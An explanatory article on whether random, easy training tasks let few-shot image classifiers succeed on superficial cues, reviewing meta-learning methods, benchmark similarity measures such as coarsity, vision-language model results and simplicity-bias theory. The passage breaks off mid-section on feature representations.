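# Do easy training tasks let few-shot image classifiers succeed on superficial cues?

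## What is a few-shot task, and what counts as a superficial cue?

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into classes after seeing only a handful of labelled examples of each class. Ordinary image classifiers are neural networks that learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs per class, and nobody has that many for a rare disease or an uncommon bird. Researchers therefore train a few-shot model on classes with plentiful labels, hoping it can then learn new classes from one or five images each. Most of the standard methods and datasets date from 2016 to 2019. The results have been in doubt almost from the start, because the small problems used to train and test these models mostly contain classes that look nothing like each other. A model might solve them using colour or background alone.

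### One task, from support set to prediction

An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled images per class. For example, a 5-way 1-shot task might have one labelled image each of a television, a boat, a lemon, a snake and a piano. These five images form the support set. The model must then sort the query set, which contains further unlabelled images of the same objects, into the five classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, use 16 query images per class, so a 5-way task has 80 images to classify, and random guessing gets 20% of them right on average. The score on a single task is very noisy because it depends heavily on which images are in the support set, so Chen and colleagues average over 600 tasks, each with freshly drawn classes.

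A few-shot classifier depends mostly on its backbone, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the backbone gives images of the same class similar embeddings, even for classes that were not in its training data, one labelled example per class can be enough.

The backbone gets this ability, if at all, from meta-training. Researchers divide the classes of a dataset into base classes, for training, and novel classes, which appear only in the final test. They usually reserve a third group for choosing settings. During meta-training, a program draws a few base classes at random, draws a support set and a query set from them, and has the model classify the query images. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors and draws another task. Chen and colleagues repeat this 60,000 times for 1-shot models in their experiments. Each training task, called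 an episode, imitates a test task. Some methods update the weights after every episode, others after a batch of several. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues introduced this approach in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), following the principle that "test and train conditions must match".

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives a recent formal account in which the model carries general knowledge from task to task and adapts it to each new one. In its example, telling cats from horses needs much the same skills as telling dogs from cats, such as finding the animal in the picture and recognising the shapes of noses and ears. Meta-training may not teach these skills, because the training objective rewards correct answers on the query images regardless of which features the model uses. If the cats lie on sofas and the horses stand in fields,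 the model can answer correctly by recognising the background.

### Two ways to learn from the support set

Prototypical Networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, summarise each class by an average. Write $f_\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, and $S_k$ for the support images of class $k$. The prototype of the class is the mean of their embeddings:

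$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

The model then measures the distance $d$, normally the squared Euclidean distance, from a query image to every prototype, and turns the distances into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_k))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-d(f_\phi(x), c_{k'}))}$$

If a query image lies at squared distances 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5 from the five prototypes, the nearest class gets a probability of about 0.80. Meta-training lowers the average of $-\log p$ over the query images, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. Only the embedding has weights to learn, and they stay fixed when a new task arrives. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the embedding of the one support image. If that image shows a boat against a sunset, the sunset affects the prototype along with the boat.

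MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, does change the network for each task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights $\theta$ from which a few steps of ordinary training on the support set lead to a good classifier. For task $i$, one such step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

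where $L_i^{\text{support}}$ is the classification error on the support set. The adapted weights $\theta_i'$ then face the query images, and the errors there, summed over a batch of tasks, correct the starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

For colour photographs, Finn and colleagues used five adaptation steps per task in training and ten in testing, with batches of four tasks in the 1-shot case.

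On 5-way tasks from miniImageNet, the usual benchmark of the time, Prototypical Networks reached 49.4% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 68.2% with five. MAML reached 48.7% and 63.1% on a slightly different split of the classes. Both papers drew their classes at random, which supposedly makes tasks easy, but the small networks used in 2017 still got about half of the 1-shot answers wrong.

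### The datasets and the hierarchy behind them

Four datasets recur in this literature.

- Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, complain that later researchers replaced their original test, which asks a model to tell apart characters of one alphabet, with an easier one that mixes alphabets.
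- miniImageNet has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each, which Vinyals and colleagues picked at random from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The common division is 64 base classes, 16 for validation and 20 novel.
- tieredImageNet, from Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, groups 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broad categories and keeps each category whole. In miniImageNet a pipe organ is a base class and an electric guitar a novel one; here all musical instruments fall on the same side. This makes the novel classes less like the base classes. It was not meant to make the classes within a task more alike, and Ren and colleagues still drew those uniformly.
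- CUB consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, note that some pairs, many sparrows among them, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. Caltech warns that some of the photographs also occur in ImageNet, so a backbone with ImageNet training may have met the test images already.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings that links each concept to more general ones, such as beagle to hound and hound to dog. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) treats the 1,000 most used ImageNet classes as the leaves of this hierarchy. Picking a node such as "dog" and drawing classes only from the leaves below it produces a task with similar classes.

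### Random tasks and sibling tasks

A random task has classes sampled uniformly from the whole pool, such as the television and the boat. A sibling task has classes that share a close parent in the hierarchy, such as five breeds of dog. In *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms*, Agarwal and Singh (2023) propose and test the hypothesis that a model can solve random tasks using superficial signals without ever learning the features that sibling tasks require.

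Vinyals and colleagues had raised this suspicion earlier, when their model scored 93.2% on random ImageNet classes and 58.8% on dog breeds. They attributed the gap to the random draw of training classes and proposed training on finer-grained sets instead. But they had also removed every dog from the training data, so unfamiliarity with dogs could explain some or all of the drop.

The same experiment helps narrow down what "superficial" could mean. As a baseline, Vinyals and colleagues matched query images to support images by comparing raw pixels, with no learning. This gave 42.0% accuracy on the random classes and 41.4% on the dogs. (It gave only 23.0% on miniImageNet, so the absolute scores deserve some caution.) If televisions and boats are easier to tell apart than beagles and terriers, the advantage hardly shows in pixel-by-pixel resemblance. A network has to extract it, perhaps as overall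 colour, texture or typical surroundings. Raw pixel comparison captures these cues poorly because it fails when the object shifts within the image.

### Easy task, shortcut, missing feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple fully connected network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted class. Test images with the same positions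 as the training images could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify them correctly.

Testing on novel classes catches a model that has merely memorised the base classes, but it can miss one that relies on a superficial cue. The program draws the classes of a test task in the same random way as those of a training task, so the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. For example, the rule "choose the support image whose overall colour is nearest to the query's" doesn't depend on any particular class, so it applies to novel classes as readily as to base classes. If random classes tend to differ in colour, the rule will keep working. For few-shot tasks, a shortcut is a rule that works on the tasks at hand but fails when somebody removes an incidental cue or makes the classes more alike.

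The fact that a task is easy does not show that a model uses a shortcut, nor does using a shortcut show that the model lacks the better feature. An invented example illustrates why. The task is to tell televisions from sailing boats, and model A embeds each image as two numbers, the amount of blue around the object (from 0 to 10) and an outline score (0 for a television, 2 for a sailing boat). The support image of the television sits at (0, 0) and that of the boat at (10, 2). Model A classifies by squared distance to these points, like a Prototypical Network. A boat at sea, at (9, 2), has a squared distance of 1 from the support boat and 85 from the television, so model A classifies it correctly. A boat in a dry shed, at (0, 2), has a squared distance of 100 from the support boat and 4 from the television, so model A answers "television". Two other models each use one of these numbers: model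 B's embedding holds only the outline score, and model C's holds only the amount of blue.

| Model | Embedding | Ordinary photographs | Boat in a shed | Outline recoverable from the embedding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue and outline | right | wrong | yes |
| B | outline only | right | right | yes |
| C | blue only | right | wrong | no |

The task is easy for all three models, but only A and C take the shortcut. Model A's embedding still contains a number for the outline, and a new classifier that read only that number would label the boat in the shed correctly. Only model C's embedding lacks the outline. The star-and-moon experiment shows that the network relied on position, but not whether shape could still have been recovered from its inner layers.

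Results on sibling tasks are not conclusive by themselves either. Suppose model A must tell a sailing boat from a canoe, which has an outline score of 1. If both support photographs show open water, at (10, 2) and (10, 1), then a new sailing boat at (7, 2) lies at distance 9 from the sailing boat and 10 from the canoe, and model A classifies it correctly. If the canoe's photograph shows less water, at (7, 1), the distances become 9 and 1, and the answer is wrong even though the outline scores are the same. So a poor result on sibling classes could come from a model like A, which has the feature but lets another outweigh it, or from a model like C, which never had it. Shortcuts are also possible when the classes are similar. If all the huskies stand in snow and all the malamutes on lawns, the background is enough to tell the two breeds apart.

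### What it means to have learned a feature

Agarwal and Singh describe the risk as a model succeeding without understanding the image. Understanding is hard to measure, but we can test instead whether a model has learned a given feature, such as ear shape. We count a feature as learned if a simple classifier on top of the model's frozen embedding can use it to separate novel classes in images where colour, background and other incidental cues don't help.

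A claim that a feature can be recovered should state how many labels were used, since a feature that takes 500 labelled images to recover is of little use in a task that supplies five. It should also include a comparison with an untrained network. On 1-shot Omniglot tasks, Ren and colleagues got 40.4% accuracy by matching raw pixels and 59.6% by matching the embeddings of a network with random weights. The architecture provides some useful structure without training, so only what exceeds that baseline counts as learned. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires a different method, which is to change the feature while keeping the rest of the image the same and see whether the prediction changes.

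### The lemon and the bus

One could object that criticising classifiers for using superficial cues reflects a prejudice about how recognition should work. Colour is a good way to tell a lemon from a red bus. With one labelled photograph of each, a classifier that ignored colour would discard some of the best evidence available, and relying on the bus's wheels instead would be no improvement. Geirhos and colleagues concede the point in general terms when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

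The objection is correct, and it means that no cue is superficial in itself. Colour separates lemons from buses well, lemons from limes fairly well and lemons from grapefruit badly. Birdwatchers are right to use colour: the field-guide attributes that Wah and colleagues recorded for CUB mostly describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, and belly colour alone has 15 possible values. Colour is a poor cue when a model pools it over the whole picture, including sky and leaves. Wah and colleagues note that methods that reduce an image to such counts often do worse on closely related categories.

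Backgrounds seem more clearly superficial than colour, since water isn't part of a boat the way yellow is part of a ripe lemon, but they still carry information. People use it too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though they suffer much less than networks do when those surroundings are missing. Water may be a reliable cue for a harbour camera that never sees a boat in a shed. Calling a cue superficial therefore requires naming the tasks on which it would fail, such as telling sailing boats from canoes or recognising a boat on dry land, and those tasks have to matter to someone.

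## How much does accuracy depend on which classes share a task?

A classifier that relies on overall colour or typical surroundings should do worse as the classes in a task become more alike. But so should a classifier with excellent features, because two breeds of terrier are harder to tell apart than a boat and a lemon. Before blaming a shortcut for a low score on similar classes, we need to know how large this ordinary difficulty is. Researchers estimate it by keeping the model fixed and changing only the test tasks, which requires a measure of how similar the classes are.

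### Measuring similarity in WordNet

Any two ImageNet classes have a lowest common ancestor in WordNet, the most specific concept that covers both. Triantafillou and colleagues measure similarity by the height of this ancestor, which they define as the longest path from it down to either class. Beagle and bloodhound both sit directly under hound, so their ancestor has height 1, while the ancestor of beagle and piano is many steps higher. This measure is uneven because WordNet divides some categories much more finely than others, so one step can separate near-identical things in one branch and quite different things in another.

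The Jiang-Conrath distance counts images instead of steps. Write $|c|$ for the number of images in class $c$, and $|a|$ for the number of images in all the classes under the common ancestor $a$. The distance is

$$D(c_1, c_2) = 2\ln|a| - \ln|c_1| - \ln|c_2|$$

Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, chose this measure because earlier work on ImageNet had found that classes close by it also tend to look alike. The formula becomes very simple when all classes have the same number of images, as they do in tieredImageNet. If each class has $s$ images and $m$ classes lie under the common ancestor, then $|a| = ms$ and

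$$D = 2\ln(ms) - 2\ln s = 2\ln m$$

The distance depends only on how many classes the common ancestor covers. The test part of tieredImageNet has 160 classes, which sets the largest possible distance.

| Classes under the common ancestor | Distance | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 21 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 85 |
| 160 (all test classes) | 10.2 | 103 |

Bennequin and colleagues define the coarsity of a task as the mean squared distance over all pairs of its classes. Coarsity is 21 for five breeds from a group of ten sibling classes and 103 for five classes that share only the root of the hierarchy.

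Values in between are harder to interpret because different sorts of task can have the same coarsity. In a task with a cabbage and four dog breeds from the group of ten, six of the ten pairs of classes have a squared distance of 21 and four have 103, which gives a coarsity of 54. Five classes whose pairs all meet at an ancestor with 39 classes below it also have a coarsity of 54. But in the first task the cabbage is easy to tell from the dogs, so all the difficulty lies in telling the breeds apart.

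Coarsity also depends on the dataset, because $m$ counts only the classes in that dataset. In a dataset of 130 kinds of device, two classes related only by both being devices would have a squared distance of 95, nearly as high as for a bathtub and a cabbage in tieredImageNet. Coarsity can therefore rank tasks within one dataset, but the same value may mean different things in different datasets. It also measures how far apart classes are in meaning, which only roughly tracks how different they look. Dalmatians and malamutes, for example, are close relatives in WordNet but easy to tell apart by sight.

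### How rarely random tasks contain similar classes

Under uniform sampling, the median coarsity of a 5-way tieredImageNet task is 85.1. By the table above, that corresponds to classes whose common ancestor covers about 100 of the 160 test classes. Bennequin and colleagues illustrate the median with a task whose classes are bathtub, cabbage, pizza, cardoon (a relative of the artichoke) and schipperke (a small dog). Their own work with companies had involved classes that closely resembled each other, such as tools in a merchant's catalogue, dishes in a cafeteria and printed circuit boards. They also show a test task with a coarsity of 15.8, which is more fine-grained than any task in their uniform sample. The older miniImageNet is even less suitable for fine-grained tasks, since only three of its 20 novel classes are domestic dog breeds and no other group is larger.

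Bennequin and colleagues changed the sampling program so that similar classes appear together more often. The program draws the first class from the whole pool. For each class already in the task, it then multiplies the weight of every remaining candidate by $e^{-\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two classes and $\alpha = 0.383$, so close relatives become more likely. With equal class sizes, this factor equals $m^{-2\alpha}$, where $m$ is the number of classes in the smallest group containing both. The factor is 0.17 for a sibling in a group of ten and 0.02 for a class related only through the root of the hierarchy.

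Suppose, as a simplified case, that the first class has nine siblings and the other 150 classes are all at the largest distance. Uniform sampling picks a sibling as the second class about one time in eighteen, while weighted sampling does so about one time in three. Because the factors multiply, a task that already contains four siblings will almost certainly get a fifth. The real sampler also penalises classes that have appeared often in earlier tasks, so that dogs and other classes with many relatives don't crowd out the rest. Bennequin and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks this way, removed duplicates and kept 5,000, which they call better-tieredImageNet. The collection ranges from sibling tasks to fairly coarse ones.

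### Accuracy falls steadily with coarsity

Bennequin and colleagues trained one backbone, a 12-layer residual network, to classify images into all 351 base classes at once, without episodes. Six few-shot methods shared this backbone, so the paper's "Prototypical Networks" is only the nearest-prototype rule applied to the backbone's embeddings. The table below compares this method with TIM (Transductive Information Maximization), which also uses the unlabelled query images as a group when it adapts to a task. The quartiles divide the better-tieredImageNet tasks by coarsity.

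| Method | Uniform tasks | Coarsest quartile | Third | Second | Most fine-grained quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks, 1-shot | 65.2% | 62.9% | 56.4% | 51.1% | 42.0% |
| Prototypical Networks, 5-shot | 82.8% | 80.4% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 59.7% |
| TIM, 1-shot | 73.1% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 56.8% | 46.7% |
| TIM, 5-shot | 85.5% | 82.9% | 76.5% | 71.5% | 62.4% |

With five labelled images per class, Prototypical Networks misclassify 17% of queries in uniform tasks and 40% in the most fine-grained quartile. Even the coarsest quartile is a little harder than uniform sampling, because the new sampler makes its tasks less coarse too. Going from one labelled image per class to five raises accuracy by 17.6 points on uniform tasks and 17.7 on the most fine-grained ones. This halves the errors on uniform tasks but removes less than a third of them on the fine-grained ones.

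These numbers measure how hard the test tasks are, but they can't show the effect of random training tasks because the backbone wasn't trained on tasks. Even a model meta-trained entirely on dog breeds would probably be less accurate at telling breeds apart than at telling bathtubs from cabbages. Finding out whether easy training tasks cause part of the gap would require training models on different tasks and comparing them on the same test.

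We also can't tell from the results which features the backbone lacks. An accuracy of 59.7% is about three times chance, so the embedding clearly contains something that separates close relatives. That could be ear shape, but it could also be coat colour or the kind of place where people photograph a breed. The errors don't show that a feature is missing either, because other features can outweigh one that is present.

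At five shots, the six methods rank practically the same in every quartile, from the coarsest tasks to the most fine-grained. At one shot, only methods with nearly equal scores trade places. The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.3 points on uniform 1-shot tasks to 4.8 on the most fine-grained quartile. Someone using the uniform benchmark to choose among these six for fine-grained tasks would therefore pick much the same method, but would expect far too high an accuracy and too large an advantage over the alternatives. Since all six start from the same backbone, the steady ranking may reflect that backbone more than few-shot methods in general.

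### Mushrooms

Bennequin and colleagues ran their second test on Danish Fungi 2020, a collection of 295,938 photographs in 1,604 classes with its own biological hierarchy. They used the dataset only for testing, and their backbone was an 18-layer residual network with ordinary ImageNet training. They drew classes uniformly because nearly everything in the dataset is a fungus. In 5-way tasks, Prototypical Networks reached 37.6% accuracy with one image per class and 60.5% with five. The best method, PT-MAP, which also uses the query images as a group, reached 52.1% and 66.8%.

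These scores aren't directly comparable to the tieredImageNet scores, because the backbone is different and mushrooms are both similar to one another and unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet. Sorting the 5-way 5-shot fungi tasks by coarsity gives better evidence. PT-MAP's accuracy rises as the species become more distantly related. The dataset and backbone are the same across these tasks, so the network's unfamiliarity with mushrooms in general can't explain the rise.

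The ranking of the methods, which had been steady across the quartiles, also changed on the fungi. PT-MAP rose from last of the six on 5-shot tieredImageNet tasks to first, while TIM fell from first to fourth. Switching to a new kind of image changed the ranking much more than making the classes more alike did.

Bennequin and colleagues also tried 100-way tasks, which they consider more realistic for someone trying to identify a mushroom. No method got more than 10% right with one image per class, or 20% with five. Part of that drop comes from having 95 more wrong answers to choose from, since random guessing would score only 1%.

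### Why Meta-Dataset found no clear link

Three years earlier, Triantafillou and colleagues had looked for the same relationship and mostly failed to find it. They made two-class tasks from random pairs of ImageNet classes and plotted accuracy against the height of each pair's common ancestor. They saw no significant trend on the test classes, though closer pairs did seem somewhat harder on the training classes. They suggested that the training part of the hierarchy has a richer structure, with 712 classes of many kinds, whereas the 130 test classes are all devices.

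Bennequin and colleagues attribute their success to a more precise measure of similarity and to tasks with a fixed number of classes. Fixing the number of classes would matter for ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks, which normally include all the classes below the chosen node, up to 50. A narrow node might give a task with five similar classes, and a broad node a task with fifty dissimilar ones. The broad task could then be harder just because it has more classes, which would hide the effect of similarity. But Triantafillou and colleagues had already avoided this problem in their analysis by using two classes in every task.

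The remaining possible explanations are the measure and the choice of classes. Height treats every step in WordNet as equal, and it can take only a few values among devices. Uniform draws also produce few close pairs, so there is little data at the fine-grained end of the plot. The sampler of Bennequin and colleagues fills this gap and gives a much clearer result, so the earlier failure was most likely due to a weak test. Computing coarsity for the original Meta-Dataset pairs would help test this explanation, but no one has done so.

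### Hard tasks with the same classes

A task's difficulty also depends on its particular photographs, which WordNet doesn't describe. In *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning*, Basu, Sharaf and colleagues (2021) ranked test tasks by the model's loss on the query images, without using class names. For several meta-learning methods, accuracy was roughly 50 percentage points higher on the easiest task than on the hardest in miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS (a dataset of small photographs). On miniImageNet, giving Prototypical Networks a larger backbone raised average accuracy but not accuracy on the hardest task.

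The 50-point gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because it compares a single task at each end and ranks the tasks using the same query images that determine their accuracy. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each query correctly, whatever the task, chance alone would still put the best and worst of 600 tasks about 30 points apart, with 80 queries per task.

In the hard tasks, Basu and colleagues saw that support and query images often differed in some respect other than class. In one example, the model misclassified electric guitars when the query photographs also showed people. In others, the query object was partly covered or had a slightly different shape from the one in the support images.

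A later benchmark turns this into a systematic search. Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, present an algorithm called FastDiffSel, which fixes the classes and the query images and then looks for the least helpful support images. Every candidate image $x_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the prototype of class $k$ becomes a weighted mean over that class's candidates:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

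The algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the query images, pushes most of the weights towards zero, and puts the candidates with the largest weights into the support set. It needs only one such step, which makes it at least 20 times faster than an older method that swapped images one by one and took between 20 minutes and more than three hours per task.

Accuracy on the resulting tasks was typically 20 to 25 points lower than on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks, and closer to 30 points lower for some models. FastDiffSel chose the support images using one network, but they also lowered the accuracy of many others, so the difficulty does not come only from that network's weaknesses. One large image network lost about 20 points when it used prototypes and about 30 when the researchers retrained the whole network on each support set. The image part of CLIP, a model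 trained on pictures with their captions, ranked only sixth on the ordinary tasks but, with retraining, first on the hard ones.

Notes on each image in two datasets show what makes these support sets so bad. In one test, all the query photographs showed objects from the front or the back, and FastDiffSel mostly chose side views as support. In a collection of videos that blind people had recorded on their phones, hard tasks had a larger mismatch between support and query in blur, framing and similar defects. The boat in the dry shed was hard because of this kind of mismatch, even though the other class was a television. Low coarsity and high loss therefore identify different problems, though papers call both kinds of task "hard" or "difficult". A model that does badly on Hard-Meta-Dataset++ may not be particularly weak at telling similar classes apart.

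### Characters from one alphabet

Omniglot images contain only pen strokes, so they allow a comparison without colours or backgrounds. The equivalent of a sibling task is a set of characters from a single alphabet. Lake and colleagues retrained a Prototypical Network for 20-way, 1-shot tasks of this kind, and its error rate was 13.7%, compared with a published 4.0% for tasks that mix alphabets.

Most of this difference comes from the number of training classes, not the similarity of the characters. The network for mixed alphabets trained on the equivalent of 4,800 characters, because each rotated copy counted as a new character. The network for single alphabets trained on only 964. When Lake and colleagues added rotated copies there too, for a total of 3,856 characters, its error rate fell to 6.0%. More training classes thus account for 7.7 of the original 9.7 points. Similarity can explain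 at most the remaining 2.0 points, and the training sets still differed in size. Characters from one alphabet do seem harder for this network, but by much less than the usual comparison suggests.

Another network, ARC, which compares two images by looking back and forth between them, made no more errors within alphabets than across them, with published error rates of 1.5% and 2.5% respectively. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, note that the 1.5% depends on knowing that every query belongs to a different class, and list 2.25% without that information.

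Their own network first relates the parts of each character to one another, then matches them with the parts of the second character. Trained on the original 964 characters without rotated copies, it scored 97.5% within alphabets, compared with 86.3% for the Prototypical Network and about 95.5% for people. When it could also assign all 20 queries jointly, one to each class, it made no errors. So the difficulty of similar characters depended heavily on how the network compared them. The same design did not beat the best methods on miniImageNet photographs, where Polis and Ilin observed that it attended more to similar textures than to corresponding parts of objects.

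### Similar classes in current vision-language models

Since then, attention has shifted to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They are far better on the old benchmarks than anything from 2017 or 2022. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each support image, they asked the model whether the query image showed the same class, then chose the class with the highest score for "Yes". The scores below are for 5-way 1-shot tasks with anonymised labels, such as "Class 1", so that the model can't just choose a familiar name.

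| Model | miniImageNet | Birds (CUB) | Aircraft | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.0% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.9% | 87.0% | 91.1% | 88.1% |
| InternVL3 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 70.8% | 91.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL loses about four points of accuracy when the classes change from assorted objects to dog breeds or aircraft types, while InternVL3 loses 24 points on aircraft. Each score comes from 1,000 tasks with one query each, so differences of a point or two mean little. The format of the question can matter more than the classes. When Wang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL all the images in one prompt, its accuracy was 21.4% on miniImageNet, about the level of guessing, and 38.0% on birds.

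Similar classes may still be a problem. The tasks draw five classes at random from a whole dataset, and five random bird species may well include an albatross, a hummingbird and a sparrow. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) test closer relatives in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, using multiple-choice questions about the CUB birds. InternVL3 is right 99.8% of the time when asked whether a picture shows a bird or an insect. Its accuracy is 90.8% when the options belong to different genera, such as an albatross and a gull, and 61.2% when they are species of the same genus, such as two albatrosses. On yes-or-no questions about species in one genus, it scores 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

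These questions come without support images, so the model must have learned what a Laysan albatross looks like and must also pick out the bird's visual details. Yu and colleagues found a gap between these abilities on one set of remote-sensing images. Qwen3-VL answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a simple classifier trained on its visual features reached 96.0%. The features held enough information to distinguish the classes, but the model often failed to connect them with the right name. The fall to 61.2% on birds may have a similar cause. Testing this would require few-shot tasks within single genera, with anonymised labels.

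In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, four-choice questions about ImageNet photographs and changed only the wrong answers. It scored 99.6% when the wrong answers were random and 90.7% when they were classes that another image classifier often confuses with the right one. ImageNet has many labelling errors, and a "wrong" option could easily have described the picture correctly, so the researchers excluded every option that they had found in the image when relabelling it. The error rate rose from 0.4% with random options to 9.3% with the confusable ones, so the random options had almost completely hidden a weakness.

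Some of the errors that models make on closely related classes can be removed without changing their weights. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Fine-Grained Image Zero-shot Classification with Multimodal LLMs*, Hong, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested groups of three classes that multimodal models often confuse, such as three cuckoos, three vireos or three terriers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL describe each picture before naming it, and used unlabelled pictures to rewrite the instructions repeatedly until the model could match each description to its own picture. This improved accuracy by 13% on average compared with simply asking for the name. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect by changing only the wording of the question. In tests with real class names, replacing "class" with "insect species" raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on flying insects from 89.1% to 97.4%. The model could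 already detect the relevant differences between the insects, but some of its errors arose because the original question didn't make clear which differences mattered.

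## Why might easy training tasks leave a model with superficial features?

We can't tell from a low score on similar classes whether the training tasks caused it, but there is a mathematical reason to suspect them. Meta-training changes a network's weights in proportion to the remaining error. On an easy task, a single obvious cue can remove nearly all of that error, so the weights then change little.

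### The gradient in a two-class task

Take a Prototypical Network and a task with two classes, boats and televisions. The query image shows a boat. Its embedding lies at squared distance $d_1$ from the boat prototype and $d_2$ from the television prototype, and the difference $m = d_2 - d_1$ is the margin. The softmax gives the wrong class the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

and the loss is $L = -\log(1 - q) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. For any weight $w$ in the backbone, the gradient is

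$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -q\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

Every update therefore contains the factor $q$. If colour alone gives a margin of 9, $q$ is 0.00012. If the two classes are siblings of the same colour and the network has no other cue to tell them apart, the margin is 0 and $q$ is 0.5, about 4,000 times larger. In tasks with more classes, each wrong class adds a similar term, weighted by its probability.

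To see what this does to a harder feature, suppose the embedding has just two numbers, $a$ times the colour and $b$ times the shape. The classes differ by one unit in each, and images of the same class are identical. Then $m = a^2 + b^2$, and each step of gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ by the same percentage. Suppose $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0.1, because even an untrained network passes on colour better than shape. By the time $a$ has reached 3, $b$ has only reached 0.3. Colour now supplies 9 of the total margin of 9.09, and both weights almost stop growing. A pair of same-coloured siblings would still push $b$ upwards, and about 4,000 times harder than the boat and the television do. (If the siblings differ only half as much in shape, the ratio is about 1,000.)

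With $b$ at 0.3, the embedding includes shape, but other features easily outweigh it, as they did the outline in model A, which classified the boat in the shed as a television. By this argument, the shape feature should be weak rather than missing. $b$ would fall below its starting value only for some further reason. For example, if shape varies as much within classes as between them, it only adds noise to the distances, and shrinking $b$ lowers the average loss.

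### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple rules even when harder ones would also work. One proposed cause is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which argues that the most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a small network that classifies points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes, but only the horizontal one after a slight shift made a straight line sufficient. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this result.

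Shah and colleagues found the same tendency in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), all the 2020 networks based their predictions entirely on the digit, even with larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training. But it also reports that networks on this task do generally attend to the photographs, if one treats their top-ranked components as their most important features. The networks may have learned the vehicle features but given them too little weight to change a prediction.

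Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias as a form of data compression. In their theory, a network favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total to describe both the rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and a shape rule takes 1,000. If colour leaves 0.1 bits of error per image and shape leaves none, the shape rule has the lower total after 9,500 images. If colour leaves no error either, the colour rule keeps the lower total however many images there are. On this account, adding more random tasks would help only if colour sometimes fails in them. Marty and colleagues also find cases in which limited data keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable cues, so more data isn't always better.

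*Position* (2026) suggests that networks may favour patterns because they occur often rather than because they are simple, and that common patterns in nature happen to be simple. The two explanations predict much the same thing for random tasks, because overall colour is both simple and useful in a large share of them.

### When two cues predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured which of several features a network keeps. They generated 100,000 images in which shape, texture and colour each took one of ten values, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets of these images. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier to predict each feature from the inner layers.

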